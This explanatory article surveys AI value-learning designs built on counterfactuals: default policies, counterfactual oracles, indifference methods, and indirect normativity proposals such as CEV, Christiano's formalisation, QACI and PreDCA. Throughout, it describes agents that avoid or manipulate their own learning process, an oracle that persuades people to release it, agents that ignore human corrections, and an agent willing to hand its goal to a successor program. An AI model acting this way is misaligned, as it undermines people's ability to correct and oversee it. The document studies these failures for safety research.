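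This rule assigns reward functions to environments, as an uninfluenceable process must. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it also averages over its beliefs about $\mu$. Its real policy does not appear in the formula, and its real history matters only as evidence about $\mu$. Since no policy can shift those beliefs on average, the expected probability of each reward function is the same whatever the agent plans to do.

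In the example of the child choosing between banking and medicine, suppose all four combinations of parental answers are equally likely. The default policy "ask the mother" determines the right career even when the parents disagree, because it assigns $R_B$ to both environments in which she would say "banker". If the child actually asks the father and hears "doctor", the mother is still equally likely to favour either career, so the child has learned nothing about its goal.

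A default policy can also involve chance. If the child would have tossed a coin to decide which parent to ask, the rule gives each parent's answer a probability of ½ whenever the parents disagree. If the child actually asks the mother and hears "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the probability of $R_B$ is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

The construction also fixes the problem in the chess example, where the agent swapped its two reward functions so that it could lose on purpose. If the default policy leaves the functions alone, heads always means the agent should want white to win. Swapping the functions doesn't change this, so the agent plays to win. This depends on listing only environments in which the coin lands the same way whatever the agent does.

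### Two agents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a grid four squares wide and three high. The child starts with money one square to the north, a stethoscope one square to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor function, and every move subtracts 0.1 under both.

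The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it visits, and stays evenly split if it visits neither. The counterfactual agent applies the same rule to what would have happened if it had followed a default policy of walking east three times, which leads to the mother. The researchers trained both agents by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each set of beliefs.

| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its true score | What the counterfactual agent does | Its true score |
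|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer | 5.0 |
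| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer but has to go and hear it, because only a real visit changes its reward function. The trip there and back makes its route five moves long instead of one.

In the second case, it avoids asking. Until it asks, half its reward comes from the banker function, so it values the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking either parent would leave it with the doctor function, from which it could get at most 0.7. The counterfactual agent already knows what the mother would say, so it has no reason to avoid asking.

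When the parents may disagree, the standard agent goes to the father because he is closer. By its own calculation it scores 5.2, but in half the cases the mother would have given the other answer, and it then ends up with −0.3. When the parents always agree, the two learning processes are identical and give the same results.

The true scores depend on Armstrong and colleagues' stipulation that the counterfactual agent's own learning process is the correct one. With this default policy, that means the right career is the one the mother names. If the father were the proper authority, the result in the third row would be reversed, with 5.2 for the standard agent and 2.25 for the counterfactual one. The first two rows are better evidence because they don't depend on which parent is right. The needless trip lowers the score by 0.4 in either case, and in the second row both parents favour medicine,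 so taking the money is a mistake.

### Choosing the default policy

The choice of default policy therefore determines whose answer counts and under what conditions they give it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) describes two standard choices. One is an inactive agent, which always takes a null action that has no impact. The other is a pure learning agent, which follows a script designed to find out the answer.

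If the agent had not acted, it would have had minimal influence on people, but they might never have said what its goal should be. In the gridworld, a child that visits neither parent stays evenly split between the careers. With inactivity as the default, that even split would be the child's goal in every environment, and it would head straight for the money even if it knew that both parents would say "doctor". The standard agent did the same thing by avoiding a question, which this agent would have no need to do because the parents' opinions would not affect its goal.

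People might also respond to the agent's inactivity instead of saying what they want from it. Suppose someone buys a household robot and plans to leave it a note with instructions each morning. If the robot had stood motionless for a month, the owner might well have written to a repair shop instead. An hour of inactivity is less likely to cause this problem, but it also gives people less time to say anything useful.

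A learning script, which specifies how people would be questioned, makes it more likely that they would have given an answer. The agent only needs to predict the result, not carry out the script, so a designer could specify questioning that would be too slow or intrusive to do for real. But the goal is then whatever people would have said under that questioning, even if the script contains leading questions or would wear people down. The designer may therefore have biased the process, even though the agent can't.

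In Everitt and colleagues' rocks-and-diamonds world, the default policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has already learned how the user corrects reward functions can predict that following this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds. It then gathers diamonds without visiting the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the default policy's result may be a good indication of what an unmanipulated user wants, because the policy has little influence on the user.

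### Computing what would have happened

The agents in the gridworld started with an exact list of environments, but an agent in a house or an office has to work out what would have happened from its own observations. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) describes the standard method, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent first uses its observations to update its beliefs about background conditions (*abduction*). It then replaces its real behaviour in the model with the default (*action*) and runs the changed model forward from the updated conditions (*prediction*).

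Suppose a robot's owner writes its evening job on a note. She wants tidying with probability 0.4 and cooking with probability 0.6, and there is an independent, even chance that she is open to persuasion. Under the default policy the robot keeps quiet, but in fact it argues for tidying. If she is open to persuasion, she writes "tidy". Otherwise she writes what she wants.

| Background conditions | Initial probability | Real note, after the robot argues | Hypothetical note, if it keeps quiet |
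|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tidying, persuadable | 0.2 | Tidy | Tidy |
| Wants tidying, firm | 0.2 | Tidy | Tidy |
| Wants cooking, persuadable | 0.3 | Tidy | Cook |
| Wants cooking, firm | 0.3 | Cook | Cook |

The robot finds a note that says "tidy", which rules out the last row and leaves rows with a total probability of 0.7. The owner would have written "cook" in rows that make up 0.3 of that 0.7, so the probability that cooking is the robot's true goal is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. If the note had said "cook" despite the robot's arguments, the probability would have been 100%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely each note was, is 0.7 × 43% + 0.3 × 100% = 60%, the same as the robot's initial probability.

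Arguing only deprives the robot of information. Suppose the right job is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Keeping quiet is then worth 10, because the note reveals what the owner would have written. Arguing is worth 7, because the robot will tidy in the 30% of cases where a persuadable owner would have asked for cooking.

The table is a small *twin network*, a graph that contains the real and hypothetical worlds side by side. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) explains how to build one. The modeller duplicates the causal model, and the two copies share their background variables. Anything learned about those variables from the real copy therefore also applies to the hypothetical one. The default policy replaces the agent's behaviour only in the hypothetical copy.

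Balke and Pearl introduced the twin network method in 1994 because abduction takes a lot of computation. Evidence usually makes background conditions dependent on each other when they were independent before. For instance, once the robot has read "tidy", it knows that a firm owner must have wanted tidying, while a persuadable owner wanted it with a probability of only 40%. An agent that carries out abduction separately has to store all such dependencies. With a twin network, it can use ordinary probabilistic inference on a larger graph. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) limits how much harder this is by showing that the twin network's *treewidth* is at most twice that of the original, plus one. Treewidth measures how tangled a graph is, and largely determines how much computation exact inference needs. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention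 Programs* (2026) shows that the method is valid for models written as logic programs if they have no causal loops.

Everitt and colleagues use a twin network to analyse an agent whose *reward function* is counterfactual. Its rewards depend on the real state of the world and on the reward function that would have been in force under the default policy. If the real reward function is private and state-based, and carries no information about how the world works, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. As with direct learning, this can still give the agent a reason to extract information by unpleasant means.

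One advantage they see over direct learning is that the designer doesn't have to specify how preferences lead to behaviour. An agent can learn to predict how people update reward functions by observing them do it, provided the same stable mechanisms operate in the real and hypothetical worlds.

However, observation alone may not settle a counterfactual about a particular evening, because only one of the two notes exists. Suppose the robot knows only that the owner writes "tidy" on 40% of the evenings when it keeps quiet and 70% of those when it argues. The table fits these figures, but so would an owner who often does the opposite of what the robot recommends. If the robot argues and she writes "tidy", the probability that she would have written "cook" had it kept quiet could be anywhere from 43% to 86%, depending on how contrary she is. Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, makes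 the general point that several causal models can match the same probabilities and still imply different counterfactuals. The figures may therefore give only bounds on the counterfactual probability. The robot can't exploit this to shift its goal, since the average probability of "cook" is 60% under all these models, but it may draw the wrong conclusion from a particular note.

### An oracle whose answers sometimes go unread

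For some tasks, a designer can sometimes make the hypothetical situation happen and collect data from it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this to an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. An oracle still affects the world because people act on its answers. If it is rewarded for accurate forecasts, it may choose self-fulfilling ones. A sufficiently capable oracle might word its answers to persuade people to release it.

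Their *counterfactual oracle* chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero as soon as it has answered, and people read the answer afterwards. With some small probability, an *erasure event* $E$ occurs instead. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. If $F$ is the quantity in question and $o$ is the oracle's answer, the reward is

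$$R = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, such as $-(F-o)^2$, for which the best answer is always the expected value of $F$. Since the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, its best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value it expects given that nobody does. A manipulative message gains it nothing, because it can influence a reader only in cases where the reward is already fixed at zero.

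Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. With one, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased instead of published, and its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the others. If a company would have earned 6, the network correctly answered 6, and publication raised the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would have done best to answer 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

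*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this oracle as a twin network in which the reward depends only on the world where no one reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. In the gridworld, the child's *goal* came from the hypothetical world, but the child earned its reward by changing the real one. The oracle can't earn reward by changing the real world when people read its answers. This suits a forecaster but would be useless in a robot built for physical tasks such as cooking.

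The oracle's answers are only as good as the scoring during erasures. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, people have to test the treatment even when an erasure hides the answer, or the oracle has nothing to predict. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could foresee this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer. A similar problem can arise by accident if several groups run such oracles without coordinating their erasures, because each oracle then learns from episodes in which people have read the others' forecasts.

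*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a more general design. The agent plans in a deliberately altered model of the world, then carries out the chosen action in the real one. In Holtman's version of the oracle, erasures happen only in the planning model, so no real answers have to be discarded, but the accuracy of the forecasts then depends on that model.

Critics doubt that training will reliably produce the intended reasoning. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that the training data contain no case in which a forecast affected its own outcome, so no one can tell from the data whether the oracle has learned to forecast a world without its answer or the actual world. Those forecasts can differ once people start reading the answers. A commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* questions whether the idea would make other designs, such as assistance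 games, any less manipulative.

### Corrections that would never have been made

An agent with a counterfactual goal may also ignore people when they correct it. Suppose a robot's goal is to follow the note its owner would have written if it had done nothing, and that note would have said "clear the floor". The robot starts work and throws away some of her drawings. She tells it to leave papers alone from now on. If the robot had done nothing, she would still have her drawings and would not have thought to mention papers. Her correction doesn't change what she would have written, so the robot keeps throwing papers away.

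The robot understands her, but it treats what she says as evidence about background conditions, which matters only if it bears on the hypothetical note. If her reaction shows that she had been worrying about the drawings all week, the robot may conclude that she would have mentioned them anyway, and stop. But a correction that people make only because of something the agent did is not evidence about the note, even though the agent's own mistakes are the most obvious reason to correct it.

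Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may ignore a real update that people would not have made under the default policy. A better script can reduce the problem. If the script has the robot show the owner its plans and ask for comments, her objection to losing the drawings could be part of the hypothetical conversation. The script would still cover only the plans its designer thought to include.

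Armstrong concludes that a default policy is no use to people who want actual control over the agent. As an alternative, he describes a button that a person can press to select reward function $R_1$, or leave alone to select $R_0$. With a tiny probability, random events in the mechanism press the button or block it from being pressed, and the agent can't tell when this has happened. The agent's rewards count only in those cases, where it gets $R_1$ if random events pressed the button and $R_0$ if they blocked it.

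When the agent sees that the button is down, it can rule out a blockage. Only the case where chance pressed the button still matters to it, so it pursues $R_1$, even though a person almost certainly pressed the button. It has no reason to influence that person, who can't affect the random events. But until it learns whether the button will be pressed, it prepares for the wrong outcomes. If the two random events are equally likely, it devotes half its effort to a world where the button stays up, even when it is nearly sure that the person is about to press it.

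### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

Armstrong uses the word "indifference" for a family of methods that includes default policies. One member of that family lets people change the agent's goal for real and pays the agent exactly enough to make up for the change. *Proper value learning through indifference* gives the formula. When the agent's utility function changes from $v$ to $w$, its overall utility changes from $v$ to

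$$w + \mathbb{E}(v \mid v \to v) - \mathbb{E}(w \mid v \to w).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}(v \mid v \to v)$ is the amount of $v$ the agent would have expected if its utility function had stayed the same, and $\mathbb{E}(w \mid v \to w)$ is the amount of $w$ it expects now that the function has changed.

Suppose a robot expects a utility of 10 if it keeps tidying. If its owner switches it to cooking, it expects a utility of 4 by the new standard, so it receives compensation of 10 − 4 = 6, which brings the total back to 10. If cooking were so easy that the robot expected 100, the compensation would be 10 − 100 = −90, and the total would again be 10. The robot therefore gains nothing by preventing or provoking the switch, and once switched, it cooks as well as it can.

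This approach doesn't involve any fact about the robot's true goal. A commenter on the post says this might be attractive in an early system because nobody yet knows how to specify precisely a defining fact that the AI can't affect, while an input field that the programmers control is much easier to describe. Compensation is meant to get some of the same protection from the input field, and corrections typed into it take effect whether or not anyone would have made them in another world.

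Another commenter objects that this isn't value learning, since the AI merely holds still while people force values on it. The difference shows in how the robots act before the switch. A robot with a counterfactual goal will keep the ingredients if it expects that its owner would have wanted cooking. A compensated robot that is still tidying has no reason to keep them, because any gain in later cooking raises both $w$ and the amount subtracted from it. It will throw the ingredients out if that makes the kitchen tidier.

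The arrangement is also fragile. Armstrong shows that an agent with exact compensation is willing to delete itself and hand over to another program that will pursue the old goal for ever, because it loses nothing by doing so. He suggests subtracting only $1 - \epsilon$ times the expected value of the new goal. The agent then has a small stake in the new goal and a reason to keep the arrangement intact, but this can distort its behaviour before the change. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent prefers an action worth 1 under the new goal, which it already counts as 0.1, to an action worth 0.05 under the old goal. A smaller $\epsilon$ would correct that choice but give the agent less reason to preserve the mechanism that lets people change its goal.

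## Values defined by hypothetical deliberation

An AI that takes its goal from someone's note is limited by what that person understood when writing it, and will follow the note even if the person would change their mind after another year of thought. *Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, was an early attempt to solve this problem. Under CEV, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were. The wishes are "extrapolated" because they belong to these improved people, and "coherent" because the AI acts only where those wishes largely agree. But CEV doesn't specify which calculation would count as improving a person, so nobody could program it as it stands.

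CEV is a form of *indirect normativity*, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea in one line, where $w$ is a possible world:

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be after an idealised process of reflection.}$$

*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a hypothetical function that returns the right answer to any question, and a machine that queries it with "What should the machine do?" and follows the answer. The hard part in both cases is defining the reflection. Two of the proposals below do this by combining a past fact with a counterfactual. The past fact identifies a particular person or record, and the counterfactual describes the conditions in which that person thinks. The AI can't influence the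 result if it can't affect either one.

### Christiano's formalisation

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines an AI's goal using what amounts to a program that would eventually print the AI's utility if anyone could run it for long enough. Christiano believed this was the first precise specification of a goal that an AI could pursue without caveats and without obviously terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

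It begins by picking out a human brain mathematically. Researchers record a large amount of data $D$ about one person, such as brain scans or what the person perceives and does. The definition then considers every program $q$ that might have produced the data, and gives more weight to shorter ones:

$$P(q \mid D) \propto 2^{-|q|}\, P(D \mid q).$$

The most probable program, $H$, is a model of one person, whereas Hibbard's first agent uses a similar search to choose a model of the world. A program could reproduce the data by simply listing them, but it would be very long. If the data run to a trillion bits, and a program of only a hundred billion bits that works like the person's brain predicts all of them, the brain model is 900 billion bits shorter than the list and so starts out more probable. It can also respond to things that never happened to the real person.

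The second step places $H$ in a hypothetical environment $T$, where the person sits at the terminal of a computer with unlimited speed and memory. $T$ can be defined without new physics, using either the standard mathematical definition of a computer or a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. The person can spend centuries there working out what is good. Christiano expected the person to first build a pleasant place to work and then a community to work with, perhaps from copies of themselves or simulations of other people.

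A definition like this can fail if the person starts a program that never finishes, because they would wait forever and the utility would have no value. A rule that stopped every program after a million years would prevent this, but Christiano wanted the person to be able to run programs for any length of time. One reader suggested letting the computer report in a single step whether a given program will ever finish. No real computer can do this for every program, but the hypothetical computer only has to be defined, not built.

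In the last step, the person enters a number between 0 and 1, and that number is the AI's utility:

$$U = T(H).$$

The AI picks the action that maximizes its expectation of $U$. Although $U$ is the output of a fixed calculation, like the millionth digit of π, the AI's action can matter because the person may use the unlimited computer to simulate our world, look at what the AI does there and choose $U$ accordingly. This links the action to $U$ through prediction rather than physical causation, which raises the question of acausal influence. In later discussions, Christiano had the person write a function $V$ that gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1. The AI then looks for the action with the highest $V(a)$, so nobody has to decide in advance whether utility functions should rate worlds, histories or something else.

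No AI could run the calculation, so it would have to estimate the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the proposal to defining $n$ as the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly. The prime number theorem still gives an estimate of $n$, since it implies that roughly one in $9 \times 10^{29}$ of the numbers below that bound is prime. The hope is that an AI could reason about $U$ in the same way. It could conclude, without simulating even a minute of the person's deliberation, that they are very unlikely to end up in favour of torture.

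The AI cannot causally influence the definition, because the data exist before the AI starts and the rest of the definition is mathematical. The AI might question the real person to learn more about $H$, but lying to them or drugging them would not change which program best explains the earlier data.

### What Christiano kept and what he replaced

In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano later separated the proposal into two ideas. The first, the box, models a person as the simplest program that fits their recorded behaviour. He thought other methods had mostly superseded it and that it had never really been necessary. The second and more important idea was *explicit extrapolation*, which defines someone's improved values by what they would actually do in a favourable environment.

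One objection to the box is that minds are too fragile to specify this way, because a small mistake in a simulated brain would leave it useless. He replied that fragility makes the search easier, because a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions and the data rule it out. He also advised against taking values directly from a model of a mind. He thought the model should instead support a more robust instruction, such as doing whatever people want and asking them when the time comes.

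His next version appeared in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded. The report starts with an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A plan chosen because its predicted images look good might produce those images by tampering with the cameras, and the AI might know this while its users do not. The report is mainly about how to get the AI to reveal such facts, but a section on indirect normativity covers how to define a utility function if researchers succeed.

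The new definition uses a chain of delegation. A person today hands the judgement to a version of themselves in a possible future where they have had a little more time to think. That person can hand it on again, and the last person in the chain gives the opinion that counts. These people live in ordinary worlds with an AI protecting them. The utility function depends on what they would say they want, which the AI has to predict.

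| | 2012 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who deliberates | A mathematical model of one brain | People in possible futures much like the real one |
| Where | At an imaginary computer without limits | In ordinary life, with an AI's protection |
| What the AI must predict | The output of an immense calculation | What people would say about their own future |

Christiano made the change mainly because he worried that an AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about the abstract 2012 definition. But any power-seeking AI should be good at predicting people and the near future. To a lesser extent, he also worried that hypothetical people in very strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions.

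A reader raised two difficulties. First, the last person in the chain might live in a very improbable future, and an AI can seek power without being able to predict improbable futures. Second, that person would be busy with their own life, so to get their opinion about today's choices, the AI might have to imagine copying them, putting the copy in a virtual room and explaining the situation. This would bring back the strange circumstances of the 2012 proposal. Christiano answered that each person should only have to say what they want for their own future. If the AI predicts that it couldn't give them this because it had gathered too few resources earlier, it can act differently today.

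That answer fails when people have a stake in the choice. Suppose the people in one possible future discover that their AI did something terrible in its first year. If they report this honestly, the AI will choose another future and they will never exist, so they have a reason to say that all is well. Christiano conceded that he didn't think the strong form of the plan could work and that it was unclear how to handle such cases. He thought many other ways of defining values were even more vulnerable to this problem, because people tend to rate their own world above the alternatives.

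A contributor to *How is ARC planning to use ELK* would rather have people decide when and how AI takes part in moral deliberation. Every proposal they had seen for AI to replace the normal process seemed really bad to them.

### A question, an answer and the day between them

Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI) defines an AI's goal without a brain scan. Before the main part of the AI starts, a simple routine generates a large random file, which Leake calls the question, and sends it to a user's computer. The user opens the file, thinks for a day and sends back an answer. The rest of the AI's code starts only after that. The AI's goal depends on what the user *would have* answered if the file had contained something else.

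The question in the file is a long random string, and the answer actually given to it hardly matters. The string is useful because it is very unlikely to occur anywhere else in the universe, so it identifies one place and one day. The AI can then consider what would have happened if the file had contained a meaningful question instead, such as "What utility function represents human values?"

The AI can answer this with Pearl's method for counterfactuals, replacing a piece of data in its model instead of the agent's behaviour. The whole interval is over before the AI can interfere with it.

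The proposal differs from most others in how it says *which* piece of data to replace. A definition that mentions "the file on the user's laptop" leaves the AI to decide what counts as a file, a user and a laptop. Leake and Persson, working at the research organisation Orthogonal, try to give a definition in pure mathematics. The AI considers many possible universes, each a calculation that unfolds from some starting state. In each universe it looks for snapshots that contain the question $q$. Finding it takes a pair of programs:

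$$f(\omega) = (q, \tau), \qquad g(q', \tau) = \omega'.$$

The program $f$ takes a snapshot $\omega$ and splits it into the question and everything else, $\tau$. The program $g$ puts the snapshot back together with a different question $q'$ of the same length. A great many pairs can do this, and most are useless. Leake and Persson weight each pair, in simplified form, by

$$\text{simplicity of } (f,g) \;\times\; \text{weight of } \omega \;\times\; \text{average over } q' \text{ of } \frac{\text{past shared by } \omega \text{ and } \omega'}{\text{running time of } f \text{ and } g}.$$

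The simplicity term rules out a cheat in which a program $f$ reads some unrelated stretch of data and flips exactly the right bits to turn it into $q$. Its partner $g$ could flip them back, so the pair would technically work. But $f$ would need a list of which bits to flip, and for a random question that list is as long as the question. In one definition that Leake and Persson suggest, each extra bit of program divides the weight by four. If the question is a million bits long, the cheat's weight is around $4^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times smaller than that of a program that simply reads the file.

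The shared-past term addresses a different failure, in which $g$ changes the question by building a world where the user is another person or was never born. It gives more weight to worlds that share more history with the original. For each pair of programs, the definition also uses only the highest-weighted snapshots among those where the pair works. This is meant to select the snapshots nearest in time and ignore copies of the question that an attacker makes later.

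Leake and Persson make a snapshot's weight inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps the universe's calculation takes to reach it. A snapshot after $10^{60}$ steps then has a weight of about $10^{-120}$, which is tiny but leaves our own period of history with a chance of mattering. If each step halved the weight instead, the same snapshot would have a weight of $2^{-10^{60}}$, which is zero for any practical purpose.

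### From an answer to a choice of action

The AI must also find the hypothetical answer. It knew the question and could search for it, but nobody ever wrote this answer down. Almost any short string turns up on some computer somewhere, so the definition needs a way to recognise the one that the user meant. The user therefore attaches a signature,

$$\text{Sign}(\pi, q') = \text{Hash}(\pi, q') \text{ followed by } \pi,$$

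where $\pi$ is the answer. A *hash* is a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length that is practically impossible to guess without doing the calculation. Because this one uses both texts, the signature ties the answer to the question. Leake and Persson provisionally make it $2^{31}$ bits long, or about 268 megabytes. They want the hash to be expensive to compute, so that the signature comes from the user's computer and not from $f$, $g$ or the AI itself. They don't yet have a formal way to guarantee this.

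The weight of an answer is then the total weight with which its signed version can be found in the futures of the altered world. The first hypothetical question is something like "return a good scoring of actions". The answer should be a piece of mathematics that defines a function $u$, which gives each of the AI's possible actions a score between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the AI's goal is to choose the action $a$ that maximises

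$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_h W(h) \sum_u \frac{Q_h(u)}{\sum_{u'} Q_h(u')}\, u(a).$$

Each $h$ is a hypothesis about which universe this is and where in it the question lies, and $W(h)$ is its weight. $Q_h(u)$ is the weight of the answers that define $u$. Two more large files, one from before the question and one from between the question and the AI's launch, help identify the right universe.

The fraction stops the AI from favouring hypotheses just because their answers are easy to find. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 0.01 and its answers have a total weight of 0.002, while another has a weight of 0.005 and answers with a total weight of 0.2. Without the fraction, the second would count fifty times as much as the first, although it is only half as likely. With the fraction, the first counts twice as much. Leake and Persson are undecided about the averaging and may replace it with a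 bargaining rule that makes it harder for some scoring functions to gain influence through threats.

One day is too short to settle what is valuable, but the user can request another hypothetical question in the answer, for example by writing down the day's progress and asking for the next file to contain those notes. In Leake's original description, the user improves on the previous answer in each query until they declare the work finished and give a formula. Queries can also branch, so that the user explores different lines of thought in fifty of them and combines the results in another. A file can also contain software that the user extends each time.

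In every query, the user lives through the same day, starting with the same memories and knowing about earlier queries only from the file. Ten years of deliberation would be 3,650 versions of that day, and the user would never be more than a day older. This protects them from going mad in isolation, but they can pass on what they learn only as text. If each handover had a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious mistake that nobody later caught, the chance of ten years without such a mistake would be about 2.6%.

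Orthogonal later changed the goal from rating whole worlds to rating actions, which is the form given here. A reader had objected that a sound alignment method should work on easy tasks before anyone relies on it for the hardest ones. The reply was that a weaker system could now output something modest, such as readable advice. But QACI still specifies only a goal. The formalisation represents the AI that pursues it only as a symbol for a program that takes a scoring function and returns a good action.

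### PreDCA: finding the user from the AI's own origins

Leake took inspiration from PreDCA (*precursor detection, classification and assistance*), which the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2022. In PreDCA, the AI works out who brought it into existence, infers what they want and helps them get it. This doesn't require a stored question or a recorded brain.

PreDCA relies on Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of agents that are part of the universe they reason about. In this theory, a hypothesis about the universe implies which programs are running in it, and a person counts as one of those programs. Someone is a *precursor* of the AI if they could have prevented its program from ever running. Precursors include the AI's programmer but not a child born after the launch.

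On its own, the test admits too many precursors, since the programmer's grandparents could also have prevented the AI. The AI therefore has to classify the precursors and decide which are its human users. If a hypothesis implies that the AI's makers were not people, animals or earlier AIs, the AI discards it as a probable deception.

To infer what the user wants, the AI asks which utility function would make their behaviour look most skilful for its complexity. A simplified version of the rule is

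$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well by } U \text{ as the user})},$$

where $K(U)$ is the number of bits needed to describe $U$. Suppose a woman takes the stairs every day, eats vegetables and sleeps eight hours. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Candidate utility function | Bits to describe it | Random policies that do at least as well | Relative weight |
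|---|---|---|---|
| Stay healthy | 5 | 1 in $2^{12}$ | 128 |
| Do exactly what she does | 30 | 1 in $2^{30}$ | 1 |
| Ruin her health | 6 | Nearly all | 1/64 |

The last two candidates resemble the explanations that, as Mindermann and Armstrong showed, observation can never rule out. Kosoy's rule gives them little weight because it assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which is one of the normative assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong said an agent would need. But if the woman regularly makes the same mistake, the rule will tend to favour a utility function under which the mistake was a good choice.

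The user's policy in PreDCA contains more than their recorded choices, because it covers how they would respond to any observation. But PreDCA does not require anyone to reflect. Leake thought it was hard to predict whether the mathematics would pick out the part of the user's mind whose values people would want an AI to follow, so Leake offered QACI as an alternative. A QACI user can at least notice that a first answer was foolish and write a better one.

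By 2023 Kosoy was developing the protocol under the name *physicalist superimitation*, as part of a larger programme to build a mathematical theory of agents. Much of that theory is unfinished, and neither PreDCA nor QACI has been implemented.

### Deliberation outsourced

Mitchell Porter objected that such proposals avoid the problem they are meant to solve. He summarised them as two imaginary functions, one that makes a causal model of a researcher and another that queries the model for a solution to the alignment problem. Nobody knows how to write either function, and neither specifies how to extrapolate a person's values. Porter also argued that non-human AI will probably exist before anyone can emulate a human brain.

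He thought researchers should work on CEV directly by finding out how people make decisions, improving that procedure by people's own standards, and building the result into an AI. He pointed out that making an AI friendly to roundworms would begin with studying how worms make decisions, and he saw no fundamental reason to treat people differently.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Christiano's proposal, because the AI only has to estimate what the hypothetical person would conclude, and nobody has to upload a researcher. People make similar educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow. Defenders also said they would gladly work on the direct problem if anyone had a promising approach. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* liked Christiano's design because it is more agnostic about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, than a rival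 that builds in a particular theory. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* adds that settling the philosophy first would require anticipating every philosophical problem an AI might meet until the end of the universe.

Outsourcing is less neutral than this defence implies. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that every choice about the simulation is also a choice about values. For example, hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to be hungry may also be part of why people feel for others. The designer must also choose whose brain to use and how long to run it. This replaces the question of what is right and wrong, which people have thought about for thousands of years, with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which they have no intuitions.

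One could reply that a good deliberation eventually reaches a stable conclusion, so these details stop mattering. The post grants that this could happen, but doubts it is certain enough to bet the future on. It also wouldn't be enough for the person to settle on a utility function close to the right one, since an AI that optimises it as hard as it can may produce a very different world from the one the right function would. The post leans towards CEV instead, because it consults everyone and allows for moral progress.

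*On the limits of idealized values* questions whether the result has authority even if the deliberation goes well. A person can be idealised in many ways, which may produce different values. Nobody is obliged to obey the hypothetical self that one of these processes produces unless they choose to. A designer who picks one process makes that choice for everyone the AI will affect.

### What might happen to the person inside

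Readers of Christiano's proposal suggested many ways the deliberation could fail. A person shut in a box to answer moral questions might become resentful, develop a mental illness after the first ten years, and give a wrong answer out of spite. With unlimited computing power, they could instead create an attractive companion, then a life of constant pleasure, and never answer the question. They might also accidentally build a dangerous AI, which could choose the utility function for them.

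Christiano replied that the person would have company and comfort. The outcome would then depend heavily on the first few decisions, which the person would have to make alone. They would have to create a community, organise it and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own. Recreating other people by simulating Earth's history would mean simulating its atrocities as well, which a decent person might refuse to do.

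Christiano also admitted that someone with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise that their situation was hypothetical, and that this might change their views about the moral importance of people in hypotheticals. Another reader added that if people's real values are partly selfish, the simulated people may eventually notice this and tell the AI to look after them at the expense of everyone outside the simulation.

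QACI avoids some of these problems because the user spends an ordinary day in an ordinary room, but it doesn't avoid the last two. The real file contains random characters, so a user who opens it and finds a readable question can infer that they are in the counterfactual.

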